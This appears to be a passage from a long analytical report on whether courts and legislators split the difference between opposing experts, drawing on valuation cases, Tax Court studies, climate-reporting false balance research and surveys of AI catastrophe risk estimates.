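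The test covers only demands, so a governor could still be averaging the experts' beliefs. She would ignore a larger demand but respond if Ruiz and Holm changed their probabilities. Suppose their new estimates moved her ideal from 0.2 to 0.25. The most she would sign would then rise from 0.4 to 0.5, so the law would move twice as far as her ideal. Averaging and bargaining can both shape the same law, and someone would have to ask the governor what she believes about the risk to detect the averaging.

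If a stricter law followed a larger demand, that wouldn't prove that legislators had averaged the experts' views. Two politicians would get the same result if they haggled over a number and met halfway without considering the evidence. The larger demand might also have made the sponsor's threat to refuse a weak bill more believable.

An experiment with legislators would be the cleanest way to apply the test. Researchers could describe a bill to each legislator, randomly varying the experts' probabilities, the advocates' demand and the strictest version the governor would sign. They could then ask her how large the risk is, what the law should require and which version she would vote for. If the governor's limit changed her vote but not her other two answers, she would be bargaining. If her estimate of the risk also moved with both experts' probabilities, she might be averaging as well.

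The German study shows that such an experiment is feasible but could miss small effects. With 423 legislators split evenly into two groups, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 14-percentage-point difference in support for a bill. They would also need to keep the answers confidential, since Anderson and colleagues found that legislators respond differently when they imagine negotiating in public.

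Real bills could also provide evidence, but researchers would have to account for why demands change. Advocates may ask for more when they expect a sympathetic governor and for less when they expect a veto. Strict demands and strict laws would then occur together even if the demands had no influence. An AI accident could produce the same pattern by making advocates more demanding and the governor more willing to sign.

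A change of governor would be more informative if the legislature, the experts and their demands stayed much the same. The law should then change with the new governor if legislators are bargaining to avoid a veto, but not if they are averaging experts' positions. Successive drafts of a single bill can also help if they show advocates changing their demand while the governor's position stays fixed, or the reverse, as could have happened during Governor Kathy Hochul's negotiations over New York's RAISE Act. Researchers would need evidence of what the governor would have accepted at the time, such as dated letters or proposed amendments, because a limit inferred from the final law would automatically fit the bargaining explanation.

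## What happens when courts average opposing experts?

Some judges have explained in their decisions that they chose a number because it was halfway between two others. One example comes from California, whose prisons by 2009 held nearly twice as many people as they were designed to hold. A three-judge federal court found that crowding was depriving sick and mentally ill prisoners of the care the Constitution requires, and it had to decide how far to reduce the population. The prisoners' lawyers asked for a limit of 130% of design capacity, and former heads of the Texas and Washington prison systems supported them. A panel of California wardens had estimated in 2004 that the prisons could operate at 145%. The judges set the limit at 137.5% and explained that this was halfway between the two figures.

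Casey and Simon-Kerr (2015), in *A Simple Theory of Complex Valuation*, introduce their criticism of averaging with this case and write that the state argued for 145%. But when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the limit in *Brown v. Plata* (2011), it pointed out that the state had "made no attempt" to show that any particular number would work. The judges were therefore splitting the difference between one side's demand and an estimate by wardens who had not considered medical care at all. They had already concluded that 145% was too high. They thought the evidence for 130% was strong, but they couldn't tell whether it was the constitutional minimum or merely good practice, and federal law required them to intrude on the state no more than necessary.

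Choosing the midpoint limits how wrong a judge can be. If a judge knows only that the right limit is somewhere between 130% and 145%, then 137.5% can't be wrong by more than 7.5 points, or about 6,000 prisoners, while either end could be wrong by twice that. But this reasoning assumes that a limit that is too high is no worse than one that is too low, and the midpoint depends on where the ends are. Had the wardens counted clinics and nurses and arrived at 139%, the midpoint would have been 134.5%, or about 2,400 fewer prisoners. The judges did allow for error by letting the prisoners come back and ask for a lower limit if care was still inadequate at 137.5%.

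A Wisconsin bankruptcy comes closer to averaging experts. Daniel Bruckner had mortgaged three rental properties to Fannie Mae, a mortgage company that Congress created. Fannie Mae's right to foreclose depended partly on whether he owed more on the properties than they were worth, and each side hired an appraiser. The bankruptcy judge found both appraisers competent and neither more persuasive, and chose values between theirs, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin's *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bruckner* (2012). Casey and Simon-Kerr add that each value was exactly halfway, and that the judge said he had "on some occasions gone somewhere in the middle" when both appraisers were competent. The district court upheld the values because it could not second-guess his decision to weigh the experts equally, which is a much weaker endorsement than calling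 the method good.

Equal weights make sense for honest experts. If two appraisers make independent errors of the same typical size, the typical error of their average is about 30% smaller. Averaging also avoids discarding a competent opinion. In 2024 a bankruptcy court in the same district held that it would be wrong to accept one of two competent appraisals and wholly discount the other, according to ABI's *Mayville Holdings, In re* (2024). But Bruckner and Fannie Mae chose their own appraisers, and each had an obvious interest in the valuation.

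A figure midway between two experts' estimates also doesn't show that the judge averaged them. In *Brendan Financial Inc v. Lanum et al* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described how a bankruptcy judge questioned both appraisals of a family's home, did a separate analysis and arrived at $210,000. The judge noted that this "happened to be the midpoint" of the two appraisals, though a sceptic might doubt that this was a coincidence.

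### Do judges usually choose the midpoint?

The US Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has warned people not to count on it to split the difference. In *Buffalo Tool & Die Mfg. Co* (1980), Judge Tannenwald had to decide how much of a $2.6 million sale price belonged to each machine in a factory, because the sellers' tax depended on it. He refused to treat either side's way of dividing the price as binding and urged them to settle. He suspected that both expected a "middle-of-the-road compromise" from the court, and warned that it might instead find one side so much more convincing that the other would suffer "a significant financial defeat". Tannenwald wanted the parties to reach a compromise themselves, and people who expect a judge to split the difference have less to fear from a trial.

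Tax Court judges still repeat the warning, and sometimes they carry it out. *Lesson From The Tax Court* (Camp, 2022) describes a golf club that gave up the right to build houses on most of its land and claimed a tax deduction for the loss in value. The club's expert put the loss at $10.8 million and the IRS's expert at about $20,000, so the midpoint was about $5.4 million. The judge thought both opinions were flawed, but the IRS had offered no workable alternative to the club's method, so she used that method and corrected it where the evidence allowed. She cut the land's value before the restriction from $16.8 million to $14.1 million. The club mostly won, even though she had criticized its expert in other cases too.

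Tannenwald's warning prompted Crimm (1992), in *A Role For "Expert Arbitrators" in Resolving Valuation Issues*, to count how often one side lost outright in 184 Tax Court decisions from 1985 to 1990. The court's figure exactly matched one expert's in 64 of them, and 43 of those matches were with the IRS's expert. Another 34 decisions gave no exact figure, because the judge only needed to know whether a tax shelter was worth roughly what investors had paid for it. Exact matches made up about 43% of the decisions that gave one. Most of the remaining figures were closer to the IRS's estimate than to the taxpayer's. Crimm suggests this may be because taxpayers usually had to prove their case and the IRS may have gone to trial mainly when its evidence was strong.

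Other researchers have used regression, fitting a line through many cases to compare the court's figure with the mean of the taxpayer's and the IRS's estimates. If judges always chose the mean, every case would fall on a line through zero with a slope of 1. Enqiebrechs and colleagues used this method on gifts of property to charity and concluded that the Tax Court did not behave like a "compromiser". *Asset and Business Valuation in Estate Tax Cases* (Jackson, Pippin and Wong, 2013) similarly concluded that courts valuing estates "do not simply use the mean value". It covered 152 decisions from 1986 to 2009, according to Business Valuation Resources' *Tax Court is equally as likely to throw out IRS or taxpayer experts*.

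These results show that judges don't always take the mean. They may still usually choose a figure a third of the way between the two sides, or average only when both experts seem equally good, as in Bruckner's case. A line with a slope of 1 wouldn't prove averaging, just as a median outcome of 50 didn't prove it for European lawmakers. Judges who sided completely with each party half the time could produce the same line, and only the scatter around it would distinguish them from judges who averaged.

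Large differences in value between cases make the scatter hard to see. Everyone will value a $50 million estate above a $500,000 one, so the court's figures will rise with the mean whatever the judge does. The position index avoids this problem by measuring every case on the same scale from 0 to 1. Averaging would produce a cluster of cases at 0.5, while picking a winner would produce clusters at 0 and 1. Crimm's exact matches form the clusters at 0 and 1, which are too large for averaging to have been the general practice in those years.

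The evidence is mixed. Shares in a family company are worth less than the same fraction of the whole company, because they are hard to sell and often carry no control. The discounts that the Tax Court allowed for these reasons from 1973 to 2002 did not differ significantly from the mean of the two sides' percentages. This doesn't prove that the court averaged, because a statistical test can miss a real difference. But the size of such discounts is largely a matter of judgement, and judges may split the difference more often when they have less evidence to rely on.

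Jackson, Pippin and Wong also examined why some judges sided more with taxpayers. The published study links the outcome to the number of appraisers the taxpayer hired, the type of asset, the judge's political affiliation, and the age and complexity of the case. According to Business Valuation Resources, an earlier draft had the judge's gender and the size of the US deficit in place of the last three. Because the factors changed this much between drafts, they may depend heavily on chance or the choice of statistical model.

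All these studies cover only disputes that reached a decision. If parties who expected the midpoint settled there, as Tannenwald wanted, splitting the difference could be common in tax disputes generally but rare in published opinions.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Suppose a building's owner and lender each hire an appraiser, and both appraisers privately think the building is worth $10 million. The owner wants the court to say $11 million, and the lender wants $9 million. If the court will average the two reports, a party that wants a result of *t* and expects the other side to report *b* should report 2*t* − *b*, because the average of 2*t* − *b* and *b* is *t*. The lender has the same reason to adjust its report in response. In the table, the judge would disqualify any expert who reported less than $5 million or more than $15 million.

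| | Lender's report ($ million) | Owner's report ($ million) | Court's average ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Owner exaggerates | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Lender responds | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Owner responds, up to the limit | 6 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Lender responds, down to the limit | 5 | 15 | 10 |

After the last step, neither side can do better. The court arrives at the right answer, but the reports no longer contain any information about the building, only about how far an expert can go before the judge stops listening. The answer is right only because the two limits happen to be equally far from the true value. If the judge would tolerate reports of up to $20 million, the owner would report $17 million against the lender's $5 million and get the $11 million he wanted.

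When two experts' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe are averaged, one expert can move the result much further than the other by exaggerating. Holm, the developers' expert in the invented testing case, puts the risk at 0.1%, and Ruiz puts it at 10%. If Holm cut his figure to zero, the ordinary mean would fall only from 5.05% to 5%, whereas Ruiz could raise it to about 10% by doubling his. With the geometric mean, Holm has the advantage. By reporting 0.001% instead of 0.1%, he would cut the result from 1% to 0.1%, the level at which both experts think testing can stop. If a legislator announced the pooling formula in advance, one of the experts would therefore know how to exaggerate to get the result he wants.

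Casey and Simon-Kerr think courts created this problem themselves. When judges average, they penalize a party that presents a reasonable estimate, so each side looks for the most extreme expert the court will accept. Parties with weak cases also become more eager to go to trial, since they can expect to get something. Casey and Simon-Kerr cite a formal model by Kenton Yee, *Dueling Experts and Imperfect Verification* (2008), in which the judge is committed in advance to "splitting the baby". They argue that in practice the experts' reports often only set the outer limits of the judge's choice and help justify it afterwards.

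How far experts exaggerate depends on how well the judge can check them. Suppose the lender reports an honest $10 million, the owner wants as much as possible, and the chance that the judge catches an exaggeration rises by 10 percentage points with every million added. If the judge catches the owner, the court adopts the lender's figure; otherwise it averages the two. The owner does best by adding $5 million, which gives him an even chance of gaining $2.5 million. If the judge becomes twice as good at catching exaggeration, the owner does best by adding only $2.5 million, and his expected gain halves. A judge who averages can therefore get fairly honest reports, as long as she understands the subject well enough to reject exaggerated ones.

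### What could judges do instead?

Casey and Simon-Kerr want judges to treat a company's value like any other disputed fact. A judge should adopt one expert's method, check the numbers that go into it, and correct them from the evidence if necessary. If neither method is convincing, the side with the burden of proof should lose. That side would then have a strong reason to hire a careful expert, and the other side would have to do the same.

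The drawback of such a rule is that a judge may have to accept a figure she thinks is wrong. In a 2006 case that Casey and Simon-Kerr cite, the IRS valued some property at $19.5 million and the taxpayer valued it at $11.1 million. The appeals court thought the IRS could have justified something well above $11.1 million, but the IRS had offered no other figure, so it got nothing. A rule like this should make future litigants more reasonable, but it leads to a worse answer in the present case.

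In final-offer arbitration, each side submits one figure, and the arbitrator must pick one of them unchanged. Suppose the owner and the lender both think the arbitrator's own estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from $8 million to $12 million, and the arbitrator will pick the closer offer. The owner then does best by offering $12 million and the lender by offering $8 million. If the owner offered $15 million instead, his chance of winning would drop from 50% to 12.5%. The gap between the two sides is $4 million, compared with $10 million under averaging, and it would shrink further if they could predict the arbitrator better. But the result is always $8 million or $12 million, even when the arbitrator believes $10 million is right. In this example, averaging gave a better result even though both sides exaggerated more, because their exaggerations cancelled out.

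Courts can also appoint a neutral expert. American judges have long had this power but rarely use it, and as of 1992 Crimm had found no reported case of a Tax Court judge doing so. She suggests that judges may not want to recruit witnesses themselves and may be unsure how to make the parties pay. She proposed that the parties choose an arbitrator who is also an expert in valuing the kind of property at issue. This would save the cost of rival witnesses, but an arbitrator who gave no written reasons would leave an appeals court with little to review.

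A court that hears three or more experts could take the median, the middle report when they are ranked by amount. If the lender's expert reports $5 million, the owner's $15 million and a neutral expert $10.4 million, the median is $10.4 million, and it stays there even if the owner's expert reports $50 million instead. This protection against extreme reports depends on the third expert, because the median of two reports is the same as their mean. The rule also gives each side a reason to hire more experts, since the median rises to $15 million if the owner brings in two more who report that figure. Crimm found that one or both sides already used several experts in 87 of her 184 cases, sometimes as many as five on one side, so a court using the median would have to limit their number.

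Casey and Simon-Kerr's argument assumes there is a right answer, which they define as the value that the relevant community puts on an asset. Granato (2026), in *Conflicting Values in Judicial Valuations*, gives some reason to doubt that all courts are looking for the same thing. He compared 20 years of opinions, briefs and expert reports from three kinds of court and found that the same minority stake in a typical private firm is worth about twice as much in a Delaware shareholder case as for gift tax. Delaware's courts seem to favour minority shareholders, in keeping with one aim of corporate law. Granato also found that bankruptcy courts explain their valuations too vaguely for anyone to reconstruct their reasoning systematically, so splitting the difference may be most common where outsiders are least able to check for it.

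### Can extreme allies do the exaggerating?

An interest group doesn't have to exaggerate its own position if a more extreme ally does. Sociologists call an extreme faction's influence on its moderate allies the radical flank effect, which can help or harm them. If legislators average all the demands they hear, a group asking for a total ban pulls the result towards stricter rules even if nobody else supports the ban. If they choose whichever option looks moderate, the proposed ban helps by making other strict proposals look reasonable.

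Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the second possibility in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a movement with a moderate faction and a second faction whose radicalism varied. Participants supported the moderate faction more when the second faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

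This result should disappoint anyone who hopes a bill to ban superintelligence will make audits look mild, because such a bill is a radical demand made by ordinary political means. It also seems to conflict with Simonson's battery experiment, in which an option nobody could choose made the middle one more popular. The difference may be that people choosing a battery compare products, while people reading about a movement decide which group they identify with. A legislator is more like the battery buyer when comparing three drafts and more like the reader when deciding whom to meet.

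Radical tactics are also a poor way for advocates to get a stricter law. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protests, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property, reduced support for the movement behind them. A moderate group could gain support relative to its radical allies while the movement as a whole lost support. None of these experiments measured whether legislators wrote stricter laws.

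### How far does a legislature resemble a court?

Legislators, like judges, decide technical questions with help from experts chosen by interested parties. If legislators average what they hear, the exaggeration game should appear in legislatures too. It may be worse there, because an interest group can publish any estimate it likes and repeat it to each member separately, whereas in court a judge can exclude an unqualified expert and lawyers can cross-examine the rest under oath. But a developer or advocacy group that will be back next year has some reason to protect its reputation.

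A judge must also reach a decision. The judge had to assign Bruckner's properties some value, and the middle was an obvious choice if he couldn't choose between the appraisers. Legislators who can't choose between Ruiz and Holm can leave the law as it is. In effect, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the law, which means the advocates when no AI law exists and the developers when they ask Congress to preempt a strict state law. A bill can also end up in the middle through bargaining with someone who can veto it, which has no counterpart when a judge values property.

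Some of the remedies would carry over to legislatures. A vote on a bill that nobody may amend works much like final-offer arbitration, and it gives the sponsor a reason to write something a majority can accept. A legislature could appoint neutral experts to estimate the risk, as Congress relies on its own budget office to estimate costs. It could also ask for those estimates before anyone proposes a rule, which would make it harder to choose a probability that justifies a rule someone already wants. But neutral experts can't decide how much safety is worth, and voters elect legislators partly to answer that question. A legislator may therefore be doing her job when she considers the developers' costs as well as the advocates' fears, even though a judge should not adjust a building's value to please the lender.

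Experts also have less to fear from being wrong about AI. Someone may eventually sell Bruckner's buildings, and the price will give some idea of which appraiser was closer. If Ruiz puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, Holm puts it at 0.1%, and no catastrophe follows, Ruiz can fairly say he had thought that outcome 90% likely.

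## What did climate reporting show about giving two sides equal weight?

Nobody can yet check experts' conflicting forecasts about AI against events. Climate change is easier to study because by the 1990s most climate scientists agreed that people were contributing to global warming. Journalists still often quoted someone who denied this alongside someone who accepted it, so readers could easily conclude that scientists were evenly split. Critics call this false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or most experts favour one.

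In *Balance as bias* (2004), Boykoff and Boykoff measured how often newspapers gave two sides equal weight in reporting on global warming. They searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* for news articles on the subject from 1988 to 2002, excluding editorials and letters, and analysed a sample of 636 from the 3,543 they found. Of the 340 that dealt with the cause of warming, 53% gave "roughly equal attention" to human causes and to the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized human causes. Boykoff and Boykoff did not count these articles as balanced and considered them closest to the science. The remaining articles divided almost evenly between those that emphasized doubt and those that mentioned only human causes.

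Coverage was closer to the science in 1988 and 1989, when most articles emphasized human causes. Equal treatment became common only from 1990, as the subject grew more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. Reporters also quoted both sides because few had the time or training to check the claims themselves. Opponents of climate policy knew this practice could help them. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, oil companies, trade associations and conservative research groups proposed spending $600,000 on media relations and judging its success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

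Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at 367 articles about what to do. They classed 78% as balanced between cautious or voluntary measures and urgent or mandatory ones. They considered this biased too, because they thought scientists generally agreed that mandatory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that false balance was a problem but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff confused scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The objection seems right. Part of their evidence for agreement on action is the United Nations climate treaty, which governments signed, and someone can accept every finding about warming and still prefer voluntary measures. The 78% figure is therefore much weaker evidence of false balance than the 53% figure, which is good evidence. For the same reason, averaging Ruiz's and Holm's beliefs is different from averaging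 their demands.

### How far has the practice declined?

In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues repeated the exercise for 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. They found that about 90% of the relevant articles reflected the scientific consensus. The table compares the two studies. Its figures for the three US papers in the later study (the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *USA Today*) are calculated from McAllister and colleagues' percentages.

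| Newspapers | Years | Articles on the cause | Equal weight | Doubted or dismissed human causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four US papers | 1988–2002 | 340 | 53% | 6% |
| Three US papers | 2005–2019 | 437 | 6% | 2% |
| All 17 papers | 2005–2019 | 2,662 | 6% | 4% |
| *National Post*, Canada | 2005–2019 | 120 | 9% | 20% |
| *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday*, UK | 2005–2019 | 80 | 9% | 19% |
| *Daily Telegraph* and *Sunday Telegraph*, Australia | 2005–2019 | 52 | 15% | 13% |

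The comparison is rough because the later study used slightly different categories and included letters and editorials, but those differences probably can't explain such a large fall. The *National Post* and *Daily Mail* published about twice as many articles dismissing human causes as balanced ones, so false balance was not their main problem. However, the three conservative outlets at the bottom of the table were statistically different from the average only under a lenient test.

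Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 82%, after someone hacked and released climate scientists' emails and the Copenhagen climate talks ended. It was highest in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement, at 96%. McAllister and colleagues conclude that people should stop making blanket claims that balanced coverage still dominates. They also warn that many opponents of climate policy have moved from denying the science to attacking particular policies, which a count of articles about the cause of warming would miss.

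### Does balance mislead people who know the count?

Balanced quotations might do no harm if readers also knew how many experts were on each side. Koehler tested this in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). In one experiment, 393 people in the United States each read a statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read a comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, and the instructions told them that Koehler had chosen one comment from each side.

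Two of the four statements had strong support. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel economy standards, and 2% disagreed. The other two divided the panel. For instance, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.

Koehler asked participants to rate how much the panel agreed, to estimate the chance that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion, and to predict how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement. The percentages were enough to calculate the chance for two members, which is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%, for the carbon tax and about 35% for the minimum wage. Koehler combined the three answers into one score and checked how well each group distinguished the high-consensus issues from the low-consensus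 ones.

People who read the two comments were less able to tell the high-consensus issues from the others. The comments considerably lowered how much agreement people perceived on the high-consensus issues but made little difference on the others. They also made people less likely to think that economists agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. The order of the comments may matter too. People were more willing to base policy on the panel's opinion when the economist who agreed came first, though the order did not affect how much agreement they perceived.

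Koehler found the same loss of discrimination with films. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten films had received, and estimated its overall score on a review website. Critics had mostly liked five of the films and had mixed opinions of the other five. Some participants also read extracts from the most positive and most negative reviews. Koehler measured discrimination by converting each person's estimates to a common scale and subtracting the average for the mediocre films from the average for the good ones.

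In all three versions of the film experiment, the extracts narrowed the average gap between participants' score estimates for good and mediocre films. The effect was small in the first version, where the gap was 34.3 points out of 100 with the extracts and 35.4 without them. It was larger in the third, where Koehler had participants rate each extract before estimating the film's score, and the gap was 30.5 points with the extracts and 35.1 without them. He suspects that false balance has a stronger effect in real news, where people may pay more attention to quotations than to statistics.

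Koehler suggests several possible causes. People may not allow for how the comments were selected, even when they know, or hearing a conflict may make them less sure of everything. They may also sort experts into two camps and come to assume that the camps are equal. They would then be splitting the difference based only on the number of sides. His experiments can't show which explanation is right, but he proposes testing the last one by showing comments in proportion to the number of experts who hold each view.

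### Can a statement about the evidence undo the damage?

Koehler did not test scientific topics, but later experiments used climate change. In *When Fairness is Flawed* (2021), Imundo and David Rapp, a psychologist at Northwestern University, describe three experiments in which people read arguments dismissing climate change, either alone or paired with a climate scientist's view. The dismissive arguments lowered people's estimates of how much experts agree, even when paired with the scientist's view. It made no difference whether the person making the argument was an expert.

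Some participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement, which describes what most experts think. Their estimates did not fall, and the statement increased some people's belief in climate change. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) more cautiously describes the statement as weakening the effect.

In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp suggests that some people faced with two views choose the more comforting one. A legislator who did this after hearing Ruiz and Holm would side with Holm instead of averaging the two views.

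The experiments make different comparisons, so Koehler's results don't necessarily show that statements about the evidence work less well, even though his participants had exact percentages and the comments still misled them. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) tested a falsely balanced article on 714 Americans. Those who read nothing estimated agreement among climate scientists at 69% on average, and those who read only the article estimated it at 64%. Participants who were told beforehand that 97% of climate scientists agree estimated 86% even after reading the article.

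The statement more than offset the article's effect, but no group read the statement alone, so the experiment can't show how much higher than 86% the estimate would have been without the article. Koehler measured this kind of loss by comparing people who saw only the count with people who saw both the count and the comments. A weight-of-evidence statement can leave readers better informed, even if opposing quotations weaken its effect.

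Stating scientific agreement as a number raised people's estimates of it more than describing it in words. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which 1,116 American adults viewed a mock news page containing an advertisement. Those who saw a mobile phone advertisement estimated that 63% of climate scientists believed people were changing the climate. The estimate was 62% when the advertisement said "an overwhelming majority" believed it, and 78% when it said 97.5% did, although many people still didn't fully accept the number they had just read.

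### Did false balance reach the law?

Boykoff and Boykoff argue that balanced coverage gave the US government room to delay action on climate change. They inferred this effect, since they measured newspaper articles and not lawmakers' decisions. Journalists may also have given both sides equal space because politicians were already divided. In 1989 and 1990, government officials overtook scientists as the most-quoted sources on global warming, and US politicians often called for more research before any mandatory limits. Industry lobbying could also have produced both balanced articles and weak policy.

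The effect of balanced coverage on public support for climate policy is uncertain. In Cook and colleagues' experiment, the balanced article lowered readers' estimates of how much scientists agree but had no significant effect on their support for policies to limit warming. Koehler's participants were less inclined to think experts agreed enough to guide policy, but he did not ask whether they wanted the policy. Both experiments tested members of the public, who did not have to vote, question witnesses or answer to a party as legislators do.

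The most direct evidence about what legislators heard comes from a study, described by Texas A&M's Bush School, of 1,350 testimonies at 253 congressional hearings on climate change from 1969 to 2007. Among scientists who expressed a view, 86% said the planet was warming and 78% said people were at least partly responsible. Xinsheng Liu, the lead author, concludes that the sources of controversy "must lie elsewhere". Dissenters still made up 22% of those who addressed the cause, compared with about 3% of climate scientists in later surveys. Part of that difference may be due to the early hearings, when the evidence was weaker. The study can't show whether members of Congress gave a single dissenting witness as much weight as several others combined.

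More accurate news coverage was not enough to produce a law. By 2009, false balance on the cause of warming had become uncommon in the US newspapers that McAllister and colleagues studied, but the Senate never passed the cap-and-trade bill that Senator Barbara Boxer promised that year. Earlier coverage might still have shaped lasting opinions. A better test would give legislators Koehler's task, showing all of them a full count of expert opinion and some of them one comment from each side as well.

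### Did climate scientists understate the danger?

Giving two sides equal weight could be even more misleading if one side has already toned down its claims. *Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, argues that climate scientists tend to do this and calls the tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They may also fear being accused of raising false alarms. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. A warmer late winter prevented it, and commentators accused the agency of causing panic. A spokesman then said that NASA would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

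Brysse and colleagues take their main evidence from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but the actual rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. For the 2007 report, the authors could not reliably predict how quickly ice sheets would flow into the sea, so they left out possible acceleration. They projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, while some scientists soon afterwards published estimates as high as 2 metres. Several of the authors defended their choice as the best judgement possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues think groups that must reach a consensus may understate risks more than individual scientists do.

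Some climate projections were too high or nearly right. The IPCC's first report predicted more warming than later occurred. *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (Plaisance, 2025) describes how two Tulane University researchers compared mid-1990s projections with satellite measurements. According to heise online's *Climate change*, the IPCC's most likely figure was a rise of 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9. The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1. The evidence supports the view that scientists tend to understate some dangers, including the least understood ones, but not that they always do.

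If scientists do understate a danger, the midpoint will be too low even if the newspaper reports both sides accurately. Suppose they privately expect the sea to rise by 100 centimetres but publish an estimate of 60 to avoid sounding alarmist, and a sceptic expects no rise. The midpoint is 30 centimetres, less than a third of what the scientists expect. Expert witnesses have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate, when a judge averages their estimates. An AI researcher writing a consensus report may be more like the climate scientists, and an advocate such as Ruiz more like the expert witnesses.

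### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

A debate between one climate scientist and one sceptic misrepresents a field in which about 97% of experts agree on the cause of warming. AI experts disagree widely about the size of the risk, so a debate between Ruiz and Holm may represent their field fairly. Koehler's low-consensus issues are more like AI risk, and balanced comments on those issues did little harm. But his participants judged how many experts agreed with a statement, whereas a legislator also has to judge how large a risk is.

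When experts disagree about a probability, false balance can make the risk look either too small or too large. Suppose 97 of 100 experts share Ruiz's estimate of 10% and the other three share Holm's estimate of 0.1%. The mean is 9.7%, which requires 178 days of testing under the assumptions of the invented case. A legislator who hears one expert from each side and averages their estimates would require only 153 days. If 97 experts instead agreed with Holm, the mean would be about 0.4% and 54 days would be enough, but the legislator would still require 153. False balance removes 25 days in the first case and adds 99 in the second. With the geometric mean, the error would be about 84 days in each case.

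Inviting one expert from each extreme can also leave out the most common view. If most experts put the risk near 1%, neither Ruiz nor Holm represents them, and readers may think the field is split into two hostile camps.

Whether equal weight misleads readers also depends on the question. If repeated tests showed that a model could help someone break into a computer network, an article that gave equal weight to a denial would be misleading. An article about the chance of a catastrophe should include both Ruiz's and Holm's views while experts remain divided. An article about how long testing should last also has to cover costs and values, on which neither expert has special authority.

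Anyone measuring balance in AI news or hearings would therefore need to classify these questions separately to avoid the mistake that Inkstain criticizes. They would also need a good measure of expert opinion for comparison, as Boykoff and Boykoff had in the IPCC's reports when they studied newspapers. The number of AI articles that quote both sides would not by itself show whether the balance was false.

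A weight-of-evidence statement about AI could give the number of experts who put the risk below 0.1%, above 10% and in ranges between, since it can't simply say that 97% of experts agree. A legislative committee could publish those figures before calling witnesses. Myers and colleagues' results suggest that such figures would inform people better than a phrase such as "many experts are concerned". But the figures would depend on whom the survey counted as an expert and who chose to answer.

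## How far apart are AI experts, and what is their average?

AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from 0% to 100%. In the main surveys, the median estimate is between 2% and 12%, depending on who answered and what counted as a catastrophe.

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The answers, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses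 the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates were 5% and 10%.

Some of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about how fast AI will progress. Two experts could accept both figures for 2100 and still give a legislator different estimates, 2% and 10%, because one expects slow progress and the other rapid.

The same panel compared experts with the public and with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Each group estimated the chance of a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters are evidently concerned about AI in general, and their disagreement with experts in earlier work was about the very largest harms.

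That work was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI experts' median forecasts were a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction from AI, while the superforecasters' were 2.13% and 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much, although participants had four months and a financial reason to share their best arguments.

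The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey in October 2023, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a median probability of 5% or 10% for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, depending on the wording of the question.

| Who answered | Year | Event | Median |
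|---|---|---|---|
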